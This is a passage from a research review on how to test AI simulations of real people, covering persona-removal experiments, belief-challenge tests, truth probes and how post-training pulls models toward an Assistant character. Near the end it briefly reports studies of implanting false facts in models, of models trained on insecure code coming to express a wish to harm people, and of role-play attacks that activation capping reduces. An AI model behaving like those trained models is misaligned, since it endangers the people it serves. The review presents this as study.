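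But even friends pay more attention to manner than to views. In *Who are you?* (November 2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues had groups of three acquaintances play a guessing game by text message. One player tried to pass as another, and the third had to guess which was real. The guessers were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is consistent with chance. In interviews afterwards, most groups mentioned word choice, habits such as spelling and emojis, and signs of diligence or sociability. They rarely mentioned values or preferences.

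The researchers then built a simulation of the study's lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. It drew on an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received over about ten years, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues took part without knowing that one player was a machine. In 7 of 10 rounds they chose the simulation over a human friend imitating him, but in 13 of 20 they chose him over the simulation. Both results could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26), so they don't establish that the simulation beat his friends or that it lost to him.

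The friends' comments are more informative. They noticed too many emojis, the same greeting three times and a favourite phrase used too early in the conversation. These are exaggerations of style, which a tester could count in the same way as exaggerated themes. One friend insulted the other player's competence, expecting the real man to push back, but the simulation didn't. The model may have reverted to an agreeable default, but the prompt had also told it to stay on topic, which may have discouraged an argument.

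The players discussed invented emergencies that were almost certainly new to the author, such as a baby elephant that had to be rescued from the roof of a skyscraper. Nobody recorded what he would have decided, so the study tested imitation of his manner on new topics but not agreement with his views.

### Training a model on Lu Xun's thought

Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored views and style separately. They built CharacterBot by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 638 essays by Lu Xun, who wrote sharply about Chinese society and culture and died in 1936. They also trained it on paraphrases that credited each idea to him ("Lu Xun pointed out"), so that the model would connect the ideas with their author. They further trained it on multiple-choice questions about his opinions, open questions, and exercises in rewriting neutral sentences in his style.

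For the open questions, another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each answer with the original passage and gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for content and style.

| Model | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before the training | 2.828 | 2.818 |
| GPT-4o | 3.214 | 2.542 |
| CharacterBot | 3.214 | 2.885 |

GPT-4o came closer to Lu Xun's ideas than the untrained Qwen did, but sounded less like him. Averaging the content and style scores would hide this, since the averages are 2.88 for GPT-4o and 2.82 for Qwen. CharacterBot matched GPT-4o on content and beat it on style. Its content score was 0.39 higher than the untrained Qwen's and its style score only 0.07 higher, so on this task the training improved the ideas more than the voice.

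Two human judges with literary expertise rated CharacterBot above GPT-4o on both content (3.76 against 3.49) and style (3.55 against 3.15). DeepSeek-V3 had instructions to ignore style when scoring content, but it received the answers in their original wording, so a convincing voice could have raised the content score. Rewriting the answers in neutral prose first would have removed that risk.

None of this tests whether CharacterBot can extend Lu Xun's thinking to new topics. GPT-4o wrote the questions from his essays, with instructions to keep strictly to the text, and CharacterBot had trained on those same essays. A good score therefore shows only that CharacterBot learned what he had written.

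Models can stereotype a person even when answering familiar questions. One multiple-choice item asked why Chinese literature had not changed much. In his essay, Lu Xun blames the absence of real revolution and progress, and CharacterBot chose that answer. GPT-4o chose the influence of old-school figures, which is a reasonable guess about a critic of tradition but isn't what he argued. CharacterBot answered 88% of all the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 79% for the untrained Qwen and 73% for GPT-4o.

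### Scholars judging their own simulations

Unlike Lu Xun, a living author can answer new questions. Even so, there seems to be no controlled test in which scholars judged simulations of themselves on problems they had never written about, though two projects come fairly close.

In *AUTOGEN*, Mann, Earp and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the publications of three members of their team, producing one model for each person and a fourth for all three together. The models drafted introductions to real and hypothetical papers from a title and an abstract. In an informal evaluation, the researchers found many of the drafts better than standard GPT-3's in format, style, overall quality and new ideas, though their quality varied more. This doesn't show that the drafts matched the researchers' views, because the abstract had already supplied the paper's position and an author can admire a new idea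 without agreeing with it.

The other project simulates Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his work on the ethics of how people treat animals. Sankalpa Ghose built the chatbot from Singer's writings and released it with him. In *Is that what I think like?*, Ghose (2025) recalls that Singer found an early version's answers accurate about his views but thought the style wasn't quite right. Singer objected to "delves", a word he says he never uses.

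The philosopher Matti Häyry later interviewed the chatbot about laboratory research on *C. elegans*, a roundworm a millimetre long. In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry (2025) reports that the chatbot first defended the research, arguing that the harm to the worms was negligible and the possible benefits were large. Häyry then suggested that scientists should stop exposing the worms to smells they try to avoid, since nobody can be sure the worms feel nothing. The chatbot gradually came to agree, but Singer disagreed, replying that science could make no progress without such trade-offs.

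A tester who scored only the chatbot's first answer would have recorded agreement with Singer. Both men also found the chatbot less confrontational than Singer, as Ghose had intended when he told it to be friendly. That instruction may have contributed both to this difference in style and to the chatbot's acceptance of the argument for precaution, which is a difference in views.

This was one conversation, and Singer gave his opinion after seeing the chatbot's answers. He had helped release the chatbot and co-wrote the published interview, *Sentience and Beyond*. He has written about animal suffering for decades, so roundworms were probably a new example within a familiar topic for him.

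The disagreement also raises the question of whether the simulation should match Singer's present opinion or the most natural reading of his published work. Häyry asks whether the chatbot might be right about where that work leads, even if Singer disagrees. Singer (2025), in *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, answers that he can always say some of his past writings were mistaken and explain why. A tester should choose between these standards in advance, because the same answer could meet one and fail the other.

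If simulations are judged against a person's present opinions, several scholars could each answer a set of new problems in private. They would then read their simulations' answers, reworded in a neutral style and mixed with the model's default answers and some from close colleagues, and mark those they endorse. If they endorsed their colleagues' answers as often as their simulations', the simulations would have captured a school of thought rather than the individual.

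## Removing the persona and challenging its views

Comparing a simulation's answers with a person's shows how often they match, but not why. If the simulated essayist turns down a seat on a licensing board, the refusal may come from her columns, or the model might have refused whoever it was simulating. To find out, a tester can change one thing and see whether the answer changes. One test removes the persona when the model has to decide, and another keeps the persona but challenges the views it is supposed to supply.

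### Taking the persona out of a story

*ANIMASK* tests persona removal on characters in the middle of a story, where choices have consequences, whereas the no-persona baselines in the survey studies cover single questions. The researchers took 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and checked that none of the models they tested could recognise or continue them. They cut off each text 50% to 70% of the way through. A model used everything before that point to write a card for each main character, covering traits, manner of speaking, relationships, private knowledge, goals and memories. One model then played all the main characters from that point onwards. Other models narrated the consequences, but nothing steered the plot. The rest of the original text served as a comparison.

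GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus each played all 40 stories. All six models date from 2026, and newer ones have appeared since.

Another model acted as a judge and picked out the decision points, where a character made a choice with something at stake. The researchers then reran those turns without the persona. They replaced the profile with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and deleted the relationships and goals. They kept the name, location, memories of past events and the story so far.

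To compare the two actions, the judge placed each on a five-step scale of how forcefully the character acts. The steps are yield (give way), hold (wait or avoid acting), press (pursue a goal by ordinary means, such as asking), oppose (refuse or accuse) and cross (use force, threats, theft or deception). The judge also read the card and the situation, without seeing the character's action, and named the step the card best supported. It could add one neighbouring step if the card clearly supported that too.

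In one story, two restorers, Caspar and Nell, have finished a job in a manor and want their pay, but the owner, Lady Isolde, orders them into separate rooms. Caspar's card stresses loyalty to companions in danger, so the judge expected him to oppose her, and he did by refusing to leave Nell. Removing the card changed his response. He walked towards his assigned room while looking for exits, which the judge labelled "press".

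### Adherence and efficacy

*ANIMASK* summarises many such comparisons with two numbers. Let y be the step the character took, y₀ the step the same model took without the persona, and I the set of steps that the card supports.

adherence = P(y is in I)

efficacy = P(y is in I, and y₀ differs from y)

Adherence is how often the character acts within the persona's range. Efficacy is how often the character does so and the model would have acted differently without the persona. Here is an invented set of 100 decisions.

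| | Card supports the action | Card doesn't support the action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step without the persona | 66 | 10 | 76 |
| Different step without the persona | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Adherence is 82% and efficacy is 16%. In 66 decisions the character's action fit the card, but the model would have taken the same action without the card. In 10 the character took the model's default action, which went against the card. In the remaining 8 the action matched neither the card nor the model's default.

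Another simulation might split the same 82 decisions into 36 and 46. Its adherence would be identical, but the persona would change the outcome nearly three times as often. Someone who graded only how well the actions fit the character would rate the two simulations equally.

Low efficacy isn't an error in itself. The essayist would hand in a wallet she found in the street, and so would nearly any model playing nearly anyone, so her simulation should make the same choice with or without her columns. Only the 10 decisions in which the default displaced the persona suggest reversion.

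*ANIMASK* argues that the true share of decisions the persona changed lies between efficacy and adherence, which here are 16% and 82%. Efficacy may underestimate this share because the rerun keeps a history that the persona has already shaped. After Caspar has spent twelve rounds protecting Nell, a model without his card can infer his loyalty from the transcript.

The argument depends on two assumptions: whenever the persona changes an action, it moves the action into the range the card supports, and when the persona makes no difference, the rerun produces the same step. If both held, the cell with 8 decisions would be empty, because a different step in the rerun would mean that the persona had changed the action to one the card supports. That cell isn't empty in the real results either, so the limits are only approximate.

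Chance is one likely reason, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.7. *ANIMASK* relies on its broad categories to absorb random variation, but a tester can measure that variation by running each decision twice with the persona in place. If those two runs differ in 9 decisions out of 100, and 24 differ after the persona is removed, then chance accounts for a good deal of the difference.

### How much the personas changed

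The replays produced 3,846 decision points. The main analysis uses the 2,824 involving characters who had shown in interviews that they still knew who they were. The table gives the percentage of decisions in each cell, calculated from the study's published rates.

| Model | Supported, same without persona | Supported, different without persona | Unsupported, same without persona | Unsupported, different without persona |
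|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 17 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68 | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The default action already fell within the card's range in about three out of four decisions, and the persona visibly changed fewer than one in five decisions. The cases where the default fell outside that range are more revealing. In those, the characters followed the card 54% to 68% of the time with five of the models, but only 36% with Gemini.

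These figures depend on a judge model's assessment of what a card implies, which is hard to assess even for people. When the three researchers labelled 300 decisions themselves, they agreed only moderately on the best-supported step (0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge agreed with their majority about as well (0.54). In a subsample weighted towards conflicts between card and default, efficacy was 18% by the human labels and 25% by the judge's, so the personas may have changed even fewer choices than the table suggests.

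The material the researchers left in place could have the opposite effect. One character's memories include wanting, more than anything, to understand the source of some magical water. This memory also describes a motive, and if such entries remain after the persona is removed, the test underestimates the persona's effect.

Other removal experiments have had mixed results. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reran five AI agents in a simulated island world without their persona file and with a shorter system prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of activities they took up. Five agents is a very small sample, and a list of activities can't show whether the agents did them differently. In *ACTOR* (2026), removing the character profile made all three models tested less accurate at literary role play. These results are compatible, since a persona that changes one choice in six can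 still improve accuracy if those changes correct errors.

*ANIMASK* can't show whether the changes were right, because the replayed plots soon diverge from the author's and leave no correct answer to compare with. An older study, *Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by asking models to predict 1,462 decisions from 388 novels, each from the story up to that point. Each prediction can be checked against what the author wrote, though a model may already have learned a famous novel's plot in training.

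### Describing a value and acting on it

The interviews in *ANIMASK* took place at five points in each replay, outside the story so that they couldn't influence it. Average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100 and hardly fell as the stories went on, so the personas were intact by this measure.

The trait scores were a poor guide to what the characters would do. Lady Isolde's card places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude played her, she affirmed this in every interview and earned a trait score of 100. Yet at a point where the card supported force, she retreated to a more cautious choice, as Claude also did without the card. Across 546 character-model pairings, the rank correlation between trait score and efficacy ranged from −0.22 to +0.09, depending on the model.

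One reason may be that nearly everyone scored highly, so the scores varied too little to predict much. High scores were also easier to get than they appear. Characters played by GPT-5.5 without a card still averaged about 79, apparently because the model could work out who they were from the story.

Digital twins of living people show a similar gap. In one mega-study experiment, Peng and colleagues asked people and their twins how likely they were to share various news articles, and how much each feature of an article mattered to them. The twins rated the number of likes as the least important feature, at 2.19 out of 7. But changing the number of likes moved a twin's willingness to share by an average of 0.99 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.39 for the humans. A tester who wants to know whether the simulated essayist cares about newcomers should therefore ask her and also give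 her a decision that affects them.

### How cautious were the characters?

*ANIMASK* concludes that the model limits how far a character will go. The results for each step, pooled across the six models, only partly support this. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Step the card best supports | Share of decisions | Action matches | Default matches | Action is weaker | Action is stronger |
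|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 59% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 66% | 3% | 28% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 80% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 70% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 80% | 66% | 20% | 0% |

When the card supported crossing a line, the characters took a weaker step one time in five. But characters who should have given way or waited often took a stronger step than their cards supported. When each row is weighted by its share of decisions, about 7% of all actions were weaker than the card supported and about 10% were stronger. With the persona, the models seem to have leaned more towards the middle of the scale than towards caution. Without it, they were more clearly cautious, taking a weaker step than the card supported in one decision out of six and a stronger step in one out of ten.

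Whole stories changed more visibly. The replays were flatter and cooler than the originals, and above all less resolved. Of the 40 original stories, 39 settled their central conflict, but only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. Another 118 came to a standstill, and 102 reached their time limit with the story still moving. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but under all six models she neither accepts nor refuses. A story can stall this way because no character crosses a line, but also because no character gives in.

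The experiment may have encouraged some of this. The acting prompt permitted caution, hesitation and waiting whenever they suited the character, and forbade adding drama for its own sake. Authors, however, are expected to finish their stories, whereas real people leave many conflicts unresolved. Each story also had only one human continuation, so we can't tell how much a second author's version would have differed from the first.

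The personas don't appear to be the cause. When GPT-5.5 replayed all 40 stories without them, the plots became even less intense and less resolved, so the personas had moved the stories in the right direction, but not far enough.

### Challenging a belief

Removing the persona tests the choice a simulation makes at a given moment, but not whether the simulated person will keep a view when someone disputes it or apply that view to a different problem. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed tests of both while studying false facts implanted in models, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A challenge test presents the model with an argument that the fact is wrong. A consequence test uses a question that depends on the fact but doesn't mention it, such as one about safety rules in a commercial bakery. Models given false facts in a prompt generally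 used them in the consequence tests but often abandoned them when challenged.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) adapted these tests to simulated people with outdated beliefs. The personas were ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Niccolò Machiavelli, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a model wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. One that Darwin would probably have believed was that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the aether.

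In the challenge test, the researchers inserted a claim into the conversation as the simulated person's own earlier reply, then responded, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The defence rate is the share of cases in which the simulated person stood by the claim. In the consequence test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. The consistency rate is the share of answers that fit the claim.

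They compared several ways of creating a persona, including two forms of training. One was fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per person. The other, Open Character Training, starts from a written account of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer in-character replies to its usual ones, then trains it on self-descriptions written as the character.

| Training | Defence, Llama 3.3 70B | Consistency, Llama 3.3 70B | Defence, Qwen 3 8B | Consistency, Qwen 3 8B |
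|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 14.2% | 34.5% | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% | 41.6% | 53.8% |

The fine-tuned Llama gave answers that suited the character's identity 98.4% of the time, and a judge rated its worldview 87 out of 100 for being in character, so it would have passed an ordinary interview. Yet a single sentence about experts was usually enough to make it drop a belief, often while it continued to speak in the character's voice.

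Politeness may explain part of this result but not all of it, because the same fine-tuned Llama defended 64.9% of the statements that the character would have believed and that are still considered true today. It abandoned the character's beliefs mainly when they conflicted with the model's own knowledge, as we would expect from reversion.

Deeper training made the model somewhat more stubborn in general, but mostly about beliefs the person held. The defence rate for false statements the person would have rejected rose from 0.5% to 13.5%, while the gap between that rate and the rate for beliefs the person held grew from about 14 percentage points to about 49.

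### When yielding is in character

A low defence rate doesn't prove that a simulation is unfaithful, because the real person might also have yielded, and with a historical figure such as Darwin there is no way to check. The Darwin persona's instructions described him as modest, inclined to hedge on speculation and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had separate labels for defending a claim and for hedging, and only the first counted towards the defence rate. A reply such as "I may be mistaken, but the evidence seems to favour it" would suit Darwin well, but the judge might have labelled it a hedge.

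*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with humans. It asked models to play people who had started online debates and confirmed whether a reply changed their view. The models gave more weight than the humans did to signs of credibility, and less to emotional appeals. "Many experts disagree" is purely an appeal to credibility, so it may persuade simulated people more than real ones.

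Other challenges can have the opposite effect. The mega-study's request to consider the other side, for example, moved the twins less than the humans. A simulation can therefore change its views too little or too much, depending on how the challenge is worded, so a higher defence rate isn't necessarily better. If the essayist would drop a view on hearing a good argument, a simulation that keeps defending it misrepresents her.

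### Probing the model's internal states

Sturgeon and colleagues also looked for signs of belief inside the models. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones using these numbers. The researchers trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements and then applied it to the characters' beliefs. They put the scores on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1:

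calibrated score = (score − average for false) / (average for true − average for false)

If training had made the model believe that the aether exists, the probe score for that statement should have risen towards 1. On Llama, fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the scores for outdated beliefs by only 0.05. Open Character Training, the more thorough method, raised them by 0.12, or by 0.20 at a deeper layer. Both methods changed the model's behaviour far more than its probe scores.

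A separate probe was 95% accurate at telling the beliefs each person held from the ones they rejected, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's. This suggests that the model can represent what Darwin would have believed separately from what is true. If so, ignorance of his views doesn't explain why the model abandoned them.

The truth probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, as the researchers acknowledge. After fine-tuning, the outdated beliefs on Llama averaged 0.43. Training had raised their average by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average falsehood. Statements with higher scores were also more likely to survive a challenge, which could mean that plausible claims do better on both measures. The link weakened slightly but remained when the researchers used the change in each score instead of the score itself.

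Other experiments show that probe scores can change a lot during role play. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B after conversations in which the model had apparently made strange claims. One conversation began with the spiritual power of chakras and ended with the model describing itself as a god. The probe then scored false answers to questions on that subject as more factual than true ones, while scores for general science questions barely changed. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the scores flipped each time the speaker changed.

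Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as the model taking on a role, not changing its beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues used different models and scored isolated statements instead of answers given deep in a conversation, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict. But together they make the probe hard to interpret, because a large shift may last only as long as the role, and a shift that is small in isolated statements may not stay small in a long conversation.

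The probe is also of limited use for judging a simulation of the essayist. It requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outside users. And "hospitals should publish their prices" is an opinion, so a classifier trained on facts has nothing definite to detect. According to *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), behaviour alone can't show whether a model believes what it was told or just goes along with it. But someone who wants to predict the essayist's answers only needs to know whether the simulation responds to a challenge as she would.

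### Adapting the tests to a living person

Neither *ANIMASK* nor Sturgeon and colleagues had a living person's answers to compare with. Because the essayist is available, her own choice can replace the judge's guess about what the persona implies.

For a removal test, the tester makes up decisions the columnist has never faced, such as whether to sign a petition asking vets to publish their prices, and records the columnist's choices before running the simulation. The simulation then makes each decision with her columns in the prompt and without them, while the rest of the prompt stays the same. Because the model may have been trained on her work, the tester should change her name in both versions and remove any other details that identify her. Each decision should also start a new conversation, so that earlier replies can't reveal her views.

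Here are invented results for 100 decisions.

| | Right with the persona | Wrong with the persona | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the persona | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Wrong without the persona | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Adding the persona corrected 14 decisions and made 8 wrong, for a net gain of 6. If it were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so the tester would need more decisions to be confident that the columns help. The 52 decisions that were right both times don't count against the simulation, but the 26 that were wrong both times are worth examining. If the simulation made the same wrong choice as the default, it probably reverted, whereas if it made a different wrong choice, it may have stereotyped or exaggerated her.

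This procedure doesn't work for a fine-tuned simulation, because there is no text to delete. The tester can instead compare the simulation with the same model before fine-tuning, or with a version trained on another columnist.

In a challenge test, the simulation should state its view in its own words, without the tester supplying one. The tester keeps the questions on which that view matches the real person's, then puts the same challenge to the person and the simulation separately. It helps to include both views that the model holds by default and views that it doesn't. Suppose there are 20 of each.

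| | Essayist keeps her view | Simulation keeps her view |
|---|---|---|
| Views the default shares | 17 (85%) | 16 (80%) |
| Views the default opposes | 16 (80%) | 7 (35%) |

She is almost equally firm about the views that match the model's default and those that conflict with it. The simulation is nearly as firm as she is about the first set but gives up most of the second. The gap between the two sets is 5 percentage points for her and 45 for the simulation, and reversion to the default would explain the extra 40. If the simulation had given up views from both sets equally often, general agreeableness would be a better explanation.

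The challenges should vary too. The essayist might ignore unnamed experts but reconsider if told that small hospitals had closed because of the paperwork. The tester should check whether she and the simulation yield to the same arguments, not just whether they yield equally often.

Consequence questions work best when her reasons suggest a different answer than her verdict alone would. She supports published prices because patients can use them to compare hospitals, but someone who arrives unconscious in an ambulance can't compare hospitals. If the tester asks whether the rule should cover emergency care, a simulation that has learned only that she likes published prices will probably say yes. One that uses her reasons may exempt emergencies. The tester still needs to ask her, because people don't always accept what their own reasons imply, and she may want the rule to apply everywhere.

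## Finding the cause and reducing the drift

Suppose a simulated essayist hedges about hospital prices, and a tester has shown that the hedging comes from the model's default voice, since the model also hedges without a persona. The remedy depends on why the essayist's columns, which the model was given, didn't change its answer. Adding more columns won't help much if the model makes little use of the ones it has. If the columns never contained her view on hospital prices, retraining the model would be wasted effort.

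### Three explanations

The record may contain too little information about the new question. If so, a careful human reader of the same columns would also be unsure, and adding a relevant column should stop the hedging.

Alternatively, post-training may favour one character, the Assistant, so strongly that the columns can't override it. If so, a pretrained-only version of the same model should drift less when given the same columns. Simulations of different people should also err in similar ways, because they all drift toward the same Assistant.

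Another possible cause is that other text outweighs the columnist's relevant writing. A prompt may include one useful column among fifty about taxi permits, and a fine-tuned model may have learned from millions of words by other people. The information is already in the prompt or training data, so moving it within the prompt or giving it more weight in training should improve the answers.

| Change | If the record says too little | If post-training favours one character | If other text outweighs hers |
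|---|---|---|---|
| Add a column that bears on the question | Large improvement | Small improvement | Depends on how much other text surrounds it |
| Give the same columns to a pretrained-only model | Little change | Large improvement | Little change |
| Move the relevant column, or train on her work last | Little change | Little change | Large improvement |

The causes can combine, so a tester should change one thing at a time. Suppose post-training has left the model with odds of 1 to 16 for a columnist's actual view, and her columns multiply those odds by 4. The odds are then 1 to 4, and the simulation gets her view wrong. Adding another column that multiplies the odds by 8 would bring them to 2 to 1. The extra column corrects the answer even though the unusual starting odds caused much of the error.

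*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a study of eight post-trained models, left out pretrained-only models because they can't reliably follow an instruction to play someone. The comparison is fairer when the pretrained model gets a document to continue, such as an interview in which the essayist has already answered several questions.

### Pretrained and post-trained models compared

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison at the level of individuals in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model gave to what the participant did. Post-trained models did worse than their pretrained versions in almost every pairing. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained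 to reason step by step. But within the Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the pretrained models were improving.

Overconfidence can't fully explain this. A model that had only become overconfident would still pick the right response as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models picked it less often.

They also tried adding a description of each participant, with details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores. This made almost no difference to either kind of model, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. The lack of benefit to the pretrained models suggests that post-training isn't the only obstacle. The descriptions may have added little information about how someone would respond in a given experiment, especially as the transcripts already contained the person's earlier responses.

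*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to a digital twin. In many of its tasks, a model read several of one person's answers and predicted the next. In 76 comparisons on these and similar tasks, post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 and improved it in 7. The table shows the results for individual respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The probabilities are geometric means calculated from the published losses.

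| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained | Probability given to the real answer, pretrained | Probability given to the real answer, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 22% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 21% | 17% |

Post-training lowered these models' accuracy by at most about two points, but it left Gemma and Qwen far too confident in their wrong answers. On ordinary tasks with a single correct answer, post-training helped more often than it hurt. The harm appeared where a person's answers had to override the model's priors, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that those priors are very strong.

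Post-training can improve a model's knowledge of a population while making it worse at playing individual members. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave three pairs of models 59 survey questions about economics. Each model either answered as a series of respondents or directly estimated the percentage who would choose each option. They measured error as the average number of answer options responses would have to shift to match the real distribution. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training raised the error from 0.44 to 0.64 when the model answered as respondents, but lowered it from 0.46 to 0.35 when the model estimated the percentages directly.

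In the played answers, differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans were about 70% of their real size for the pretrained models and about twice their real size for the post-trained ones. Post-training may therefore encourage stereotyping as well as reversion. According to *SimBench* (2025), pretrained models are generally more accurate on questions that divide people, while post-trained models do better where people agree.

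### Variety that doesn't belong to anyone

Although these results seem to favor pretrained models, their more varied answers may not match the right people. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B at successive stages of post-training. At each stage, the model received short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and predicted their answers. Spread here is the ratio of standard deviations.

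| Stage | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After imitating example dialogues | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After training on preferred replies | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| Most common answer to each question | 52.6% | 0 |

The first stage removed half the spread, yet accuracy rose slightly. Accuracy should have fallen if the lost variation had reflected real differences between respondents, so much of the pretrained model's variety probably didn't match those differences. At every stage, the model was no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

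*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found something similar in Olmo 3 7B. The share of its advice that was mainly reassuring rose from 26.9% before post-training to 70.2% after the first stage and 74.0% in the finished model, which clearly shows a default voice forming. But at every stage, the type of advice matched what a human had given in the same situation little better than chance, with agreement of about 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

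Post-training can strengthen a persona's effect on a model's answers as well as weaken it. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute at a time, such as a person's tolerance for risk, and measured how far the answer moved. Across seven pairs of small models, the average effect after post-training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size before. In OLMo 3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three types of task.

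Larger effects weren't necessarily more accurate. In a separate comparison with human surveys, Zhou and colleagues found that choosing the more responsive model could worsen the match. Adjusting the temperature recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the models still ranked some groups in the wrong order.

So post-training seems to narrow answers, inflate confidence and distort differences between groups. The evidence that a pretrained model would come closer to the essayist's own view is weaker. It also comes from fairly small models, because the leading companies don't release the pretrained versions of their best models.

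### The Assistant Axis

If post-training favours one character, that character may be visible in the model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Five sets of instructions and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role, and a judge model discarded those that didn't play the part. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and repeated the procedure with the model acting as itself. The axis is the difference between two averages:

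Assistant Axis = (average as the Assistant) − (average across the roles)

An activation that points further in this direction is more typical of the Assistant. As a check, the researchers used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the roles differed most. It was close to the Assistant Axis in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were near the Assistant at one end, while ghosts, hermits and bards were towards the other.

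This axis partly exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from the post-trained versions of two models, then steered the pretrained versions by adding it to their activations during text generation. Steering towards the Assistant made the pretrained models complete "My job is to" more often with the work of a therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. A pretrained model already represents helpful professionals along this axis, though it doesn't write as one by default. Using a pretrained model for simulation may therefore weaken the pull towards the Assistant without removing it.

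Steering post-trained models the other way made them commit more fully to a role. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it said before steering that Alibaba had developed it. After some steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the question. Anthropic's summary of the study suggests that this style may lie at the extreme of "average role-playing".

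That is a drawback if the axis is used as a remedy. Steering moves the model away from the Assistant and towards an average of many characters, none of whom is the essayist. Her simulation might stop hedging but start preaching about fences. Lu and colleagues did not test whether steering makes a real person's simulated opinions more accurate, so a tester who tries it should score how accurately the simulation predicts her views on new questions, as well as how well it stays in role.

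The study also introduced activation capping, a safety measure with the opposite aim. It stops activations from moving too far from the Assistant's usual range, and cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60%. It could plausibly increase reversion in a simulation, since it keeps the model closer to the character the simulation is meant to replace.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues' "persona selection model" is the hypothesis that post-training refines one of the many characters a model can play, which is one possible explanation for why this axis exists. If the hypothesis is right, reversion comes from the weight the model gives the Assistant. Kang and colleagues' view would instead suggest that the model has lost the ability to play the essayist.

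Some of the evidence comes from models trained to write insecure code, which may go on to express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training prompts ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues argue that training shifts the model towards the kind of character who would write the replies it is trained on. Someone who plants flaws in code is probably malicious, unless they were asked to and are just following instructions.

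When researchers strengthen the internal features that represent sycophancy or sarcasm in stories about people, the Assistant also becomes more sycophantic or sarcastic. The model therefore seems to use some of the same features to represent the Assistant and other characters.

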